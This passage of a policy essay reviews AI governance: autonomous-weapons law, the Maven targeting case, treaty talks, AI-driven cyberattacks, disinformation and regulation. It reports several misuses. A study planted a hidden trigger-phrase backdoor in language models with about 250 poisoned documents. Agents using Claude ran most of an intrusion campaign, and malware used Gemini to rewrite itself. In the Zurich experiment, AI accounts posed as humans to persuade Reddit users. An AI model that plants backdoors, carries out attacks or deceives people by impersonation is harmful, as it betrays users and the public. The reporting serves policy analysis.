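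This closes the gap in theory, but in practice an injured state has to press its claim, and often no court has the power to hear it. The duty to punish subordinates also helps less than it first appears to, because a weapon is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so the duty applies only to the choices of the people around it. West concedes that there will be rare cases in which nobody has done anything punishable. How rare they are depends on how often the software fails unexpectedly, which lawyers cannot determine.

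She is more convincing when she argues that commanders need a predictable system and troops who have trained with it before they can accept responsibility. For systems that keep learning, she takes up Peter Margulies's idea of "dynamic diligence", under which a unit would monitor the system throughout, be able to shut it down at any time, and limit how long and over what area it could operate.

### Maven and the school in Minab

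The essays focus on weapons, but some of the hardest questions about human control have come from decision-support systems. Palantir's Maven system helps officers find and choose targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

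Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. The Next Web reported his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

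A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Each decision could have taken longer, since many teams can work at once and officers may have prepared some targets long before, but the rate gives an idea of how much checking there was to do. If the press reports are right, a person approved the strike in advance, which meets Mazzolin's stricter test, but the approval was worth very little because it relied on old information.

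West's paper fits the Minab case better than Mazzolin's essay. She writes that commanders should know how often the data is updated and how the system weighs new information against old before they rely on AI to choose targets. Under Article 57, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether a person or a machine proposed it. Investigators can therefore answer the legal question about Minab without deciding whether the software or the staff made the first mistake. They would need to know what checks were possible and who skipped them.

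West also warns of automation bias, the tendency to prefer a computer's answer regardless of its error rate. She treats it mainly as a matter of training, but training will not help much if events move too fast for operators to question the machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile.

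Even with stronger wording, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 would be of little use for software that only recommends targets. The directive covers only weapon systems, so such software appears to fall outside it.

### A treaty, and Canada's part in it

The CCW's expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 and has achieved little since (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024, *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*). At the review conference of November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate"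 had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia. The Associated Press likewise reports that campaigners accused both countries of blocking stronger language. States must also adopt the eventual instrument by consensus, so either country can still stop it.

No single state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The resolution called for consultations in New York the following year. These resolutions are not binding, but they give supporters of a treaty another place to meet.

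The United States has preferred a voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. West reports that 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. Russia and China had not. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and asks states to train their personnel against automation bias. The drafters chose the term "appropriate care", which has no fixed meaning in the law of war, over "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment".

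Craig Martin, a law professor at Washburn University, argues for binding rules in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2024). He doubts that a machine can weigh civilian deaths against military gain, as proportionality requires. West notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has a related worry about distinction, because people surrender or react to wounds in too many ways for programmers to list. West replies that many attacks don't raise such hard questions, and that many states already use computers to estimate civilian harm. Martin has the stronger argument on this point, because an estimate of how many civilians will die does not settle whether that number is excessive.

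Opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough. According to Sweijs and Romansky, some also fear that work on new norms would draw attention and resources away from applying the old ones. The practical objections are stronger. Inspectors cannot easily tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one, and the states most likely to build autonomous weapons are the least likely to sign. A treaty that required approval for every shot would also rule out defences that navies have used for decades. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, with limits on where and for how long others may operate, would allow those defences but would not solve the problems of inspection and states refusing to sign.

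Canada has moved between these positions. In a December 2019 mandate letter, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The 2020 collection does not mention this instruction. In 2022 Canada submitted a joint paper with the United States on principles and good practices. It then became co-leader, with Portugal, of the American declaration's working group on accountability. West's paper was meant to support that work, and she advises Canada to concentrate on military doctrine and training. Canada was not among the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations before the 2026 conference, a group that the Associated Press lists as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

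Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now look outside the CCW. Canada did this after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996. It invited willing governments to Ottawa, where they signed a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the treaty still made landmines much less acceptable, although several of Russia's neighbours have left it since the invasion of Ukraine.

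## Cyber conflict, disinformation and rules for civilian AI

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the hostile acts that worried King and Shull in 2020. Hackers and propagandists work below the threshold of armed conflict, usually with the same commercial AI that everyone else uses, so rules that affect them have to apply to civilian companies.

### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

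Horowitz expects countries to target each other's algorithms. A rival could steal one by hacking, use data poisoning to keep an opponent's system from ever working properly, or deceive a finished system with false inputs. He thinks the ability to prevent these attacks will help determine which countries gain from AI.

Copying has turned out to be easier than Horowitz supposed, because a rival doesn't have to break into a developer's systems. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed distillation as a threat in February. That month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The copy is imperfect but costs far less than the original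 research, which fits Horowitz's view that most leads in AI will be short.

The evidence on data poisoning comes mainly from laboratories. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a hidden fault in a language model, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. The fault in the experiment was harmless, making the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. More dangerous faults may be harder to plant.

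Gill is more concerned about AI as the attacker. He wrote that cyberweapons in 2020 did not mutate during use, but that future ones might do so by themselves in response to a defender's countermeasures, which could give them strategic effects. In November 2025 Google described an early example, a malicious program called PROMPTFLUX that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code and then saves the disguised version. Google classed it as experimental. It is also vulnerable because it depends on a commercial model whose owner can cut off its access.

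Attackers have made faster progress with AI agents that run the operation from outside. Also in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. When eSecurity Planet published *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* in September 2026, Google had still not seen an attack run entirely by AI, but two months later it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that examines security updates, identifies the flaw the vendor has just fixed, and attacks through it without any human involvement. The victims appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites.

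Attackers can therefore use a security update to find the flaw it fixes, and owners have less time to install it. Google counted 22 exploited "zero-days", flaws unknown to the vendor, in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The new tools also leave many traces, and most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared after one pair of updates in October did not work.

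*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the agency, AI has changed the speed and scale of the attacks, but not the hackers' tactics or the flaws they exploit. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) adds that the agency would not say how many federal victims there were. Canadian officials described cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. In Switzerland, four of the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical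 Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

Gill was right to expect AI to matter in cyberwarfare. He described a weapon that would mutate to get past defenders, but so far the advantage of AI tools, as of 2026, is mainly just speed. They work best against organisations that are slow to install updates. They also suit hybrid methods, which depend on deniability. Otto notes that Google named no state or group behind the automated attack. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but somebody else could have planted those comments.

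### Why Bradshaw blames the platforms

During the Cold War, Soviet operatives spread the story that AIDS came from an American biological weapons experiment. Bradshaw uses this case to show that the methods of disinformation are old. The story fed suspicion among gay men and people of colour, whom the epidemic hit hardest and whose government had been slow to respond. Decades later, many people still held such beliefs, which affected their treatment.

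Campaigns like this used to be slow, expensive and short of data. Bradshaw argues that four features of social media platforms have made them quick and cheap.

Aggregation is the collection of data about what users read, like and do. Platforms use it to target advertising, and a foreign government can buy the same advertising to mobilise one group of voters and discourage another, as Russian agents did before the 2016 American election. Platforms have since tried verifying accounts and restricting which currencies buyers can use, but foreign buyers have found ways around both measures. If the algorithms that select which posts people see favour those likely to spread, a sensational lie can rank above a dull correction without the propagandist paying for it.

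Anonymity lets a state employee pass for an angry neighbour, or threaten a journalist without consequences. With automation, one operator can run large numbers of anonymous accounts. When they all like and share the same post, an idea looks popular and may reach the list of trending topics, where real people find it. The same accounts can also send large amounts of abuse to an activist.

Because these features reinforce one another, Bradshaw calls disinformation a systems problem. If a moderator deletes a false post, the fake accounts can publish another, and the algorithm will promote that one too. The usual remedies are fact-checks, warning labels, and laws that make platforms remove harmful content, often without defining harm. She compares them to whack-a-mole. Her diagnosis is persuasive, but she does not say which features to change or how. Some changes, such as restricting the anonymity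 that trolls rely on, would also hurt people she wants to protect, because activists under repressive governments need it too.

The European Union has come close to her approach. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including risks to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros under the act. The fine did not depend on the content of any post, and one reason for it was that anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked a verified account.

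### Chatbots behind political accounts

Bradshaw asked in 2020 what would happen when somebody put sophisticated chatbots behind political accounts, and how platforms would tell them from people. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, in some cases posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and won more than 100 awards. According to the researchers, no user suspected a machine. The researchers had not told the users or the moderators about the experiment, and after an outcry they decided against publishing the study. People come to this forum willing to be persuaded, so the accounts would probably have changed fewer minds elsewhere, but there is little reason to think other users would have been better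 at spotting them.

In other experiments, people knew they were taking part. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters discuss candidates with a chatbot before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, one conversation moved a candidate's opponents by about ten percentage points. The American effects were smaller, at most about four points on a 100-point scale, but still larger than those of typical campaign advertising. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

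These participants had agreed to a conversation, but a propagandist first has to get people's attention, and publishing more does not guarantee it. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet few people visit the sites. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) studied a site with Russian links that began using OpenAI's models. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them as persuasive as before. The study did not measure the effect on public opinion.

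One of the best measurements of a real influence campaign is a 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues, which compared what about 1,500 Americans could have seen on Twitter with their answers to surveys before and after the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covers one platform, and human employees wrote much of the material. Chatbots that hold long conversations might be more persuasive, but the evidence for this comes from experiments. States sometimes act before anyone has established how many votes a campaign changed. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign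 on TikTok.

### Design norms or non-proliferation

According to King and Shull, Araya and Nieto-Gómez think the hardest part of AI policy is identifying exactly what a government should regulate. Because AI goes into so many other products, they prefer design norms to a non-proliferation regime, which needs something inspectors can list and count, such as warheads or enriched uranium. King and Shull add that many of the regulators already exist. In the United States, separate agencies regulate car safety and emissions, and both can keep doing so when software drives the car.

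AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its argument on three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses than nuclear fission, governments cannot easily withhold its ingredients, and its strategic effects come by degrees. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that national standards weaken when countries compete to have the loosest rules. For powerful technologies with military implications, it finds a strong historical precedent for only one multilateral approach, which is non-proliferation combined with norms about use.

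Nobody could keep image recognition from spreading, but the largest models need advanced chips that very few companies can make, and governments can restrict those chips. November's automated cyberattack exposed a gap in design norms. The hackers combined leading commercial models with others they ran themselves. A company can build its model to refuse such work and watch for customers who try to get round the refusal, but it has no control over a model on somebody else's computer.

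In a 2022 paper, Araya and King expected a long-term pursuit of AI treaties modelled on the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, and warned that time to negotiate might be running out. This need not contradict Araya's earlier essay, since design norms could cover civilian products while treaties covered weapons, but it does suggest that he no longer thought norms would be enough.

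### Vihul's forecast and the EU AI Act

Vihul expected regulators to begin with narrow rules, as several European countries had done when they required companies to report nanomaterials. Legislation would follow, and she expected the European Union to lead, with rules that would also affect foreign companies selling there, as its data protection law had. International law would play little part, though states might eventually want a "uniform law" treaty, under which each would pass matching national laws on subjects such as safety standards, liability and certification.

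Vihul was right about the European Union. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, five months after the collection appeared, and the act entered into force in August 2024. It applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market. But it is the kind of overarching law that Vihul had ruled out for the near future. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and policing, and has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Her concern that such a law would be hard to write had some basis, since the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay most of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

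The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A police force using face recognition in an ordinary investigation must therefore comply with the act, but an intelligence service may use the same technique for national security without complying. Vihul cites Clearview AI, which collected several billion images from the internet so that customers could identify strangers, as an example of the harm that self-regulation allows. The act now bans building face databases by indiscriminate collection, though the exemption applies to this ban too. The act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, which resolves Bradshaw's question about how to tell bots from people only where the operator obeys European law.

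No treaty of the kind Vihul imagined has followed. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Canada signed it the following February. The convention commits states to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it largely lets them decide how, and it does not cover national defence. Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

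### Contracts, licences and private regulators

Medeiros looks for rules that can take effect without waiting for legislation. Contracts can provide them because their terms bind every party that signs, whereas a company's ethical principles do not bind anyone else. If companies commonly put similar terms on ethics and security into their AI contracts, these would become a minimum standard.

Anthropic tried something like this with the Pentagon. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey write on the international law blog Opinio Juris that the affair began as a "quiet contract dispute". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved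 to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. The war on Iran began the next day, reportedly with Claude still running in Maven. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

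Medeiros acknowledges that contract terms require the agreement of both parties. That may be a small obstacle between two companies of similar size, but a government can take its business elsewhere and punish the supplier, so contracts are a weak way to control armed forces. They can still make a disagreement public, which voluntary principles seldom do.

She also suggests that open-source licences could list permitted and prohibited uses, so that the conditions would spread with the software. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had nevertheless adapted Llama for military purposes. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take back a model that anyone could download. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors would be exempt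 from the ban. Such licences may influence companies that fear a lawsuit, but not foreign armies.

Her most ambitious idea is a "regulatory market". Government would set the goals for a field of AI, and private regulators would compete for the right to decide how companies should meet them. This might attract technical experts whom a ministry could not hire, and competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper methods. The danger is capture, in which the regulator serves the companies it supervises. Medeiros raises this objection herself, but her reply that "it will be important to ensure that private regulators act independently" only restates the problem. If AI companies can choose their regulator, they have a reason to choose a lenient one, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for a generous credit rating. Government would need enough expertise to notice the leniency and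 withdraw the regulator's licence, and a shortage of expertise is one reason for using private regulators. In the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine*, Nur Laiq is more specific about the United Nations' dealings with technology companies, asking for strict transparency and rules on conflicts of interest, and private regulators would need at least the same safeguards.

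### The four recommendations

King and Shull end their introduction with four recommendations. Policy makers should build a network of trusted experts from several disciplines and consult it regularly. They should keep their strategies flexible enough to change with the technology. They should work with the private sector to identify the AI applications that most need rules, and move quickly on matters such as micro-targeting and foreign influence. Finally, they should work with international bodies to make global frameworks consistent with national law and to protect human rights from design to implementation.

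The advice about experts is specific enough to check, because one can see whether a government has such a network and count how often it meets. The advice to choose applications can be checked in part. For example, critics can compare the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses with the harms that occur. Flexibility is much harder to test, since hardly any government would call its strategy rigid. The human rights recommendation falls in between. Anyone can see whether a framework mentions privacy or freedom of thought, but finding out whether engineers respected these rights "at every stage" would take audits, which King and Shull do not propose.

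The United Nations has since built something like a global version of the expert network. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's main task is to summarise research for all governments in an annual report, whereas King and Shull had in mind advisers whom officials could call when something new came up. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

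The Dialogue is closer to their fourth recommendation, but it is a discussion forum and cannot make binding rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue aim for a global roadmap and hear from people governed by AI as well as those who build it. A roadmap would at least give observers something to check. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, warns that if the Dialogue fails, national rules could drift further apart and cross-border harm could become harder to manage. King and Shull thought the most significant and complicated problems of AI governance lay in defence, national security and international relations, but the General Assembly restricted both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses.
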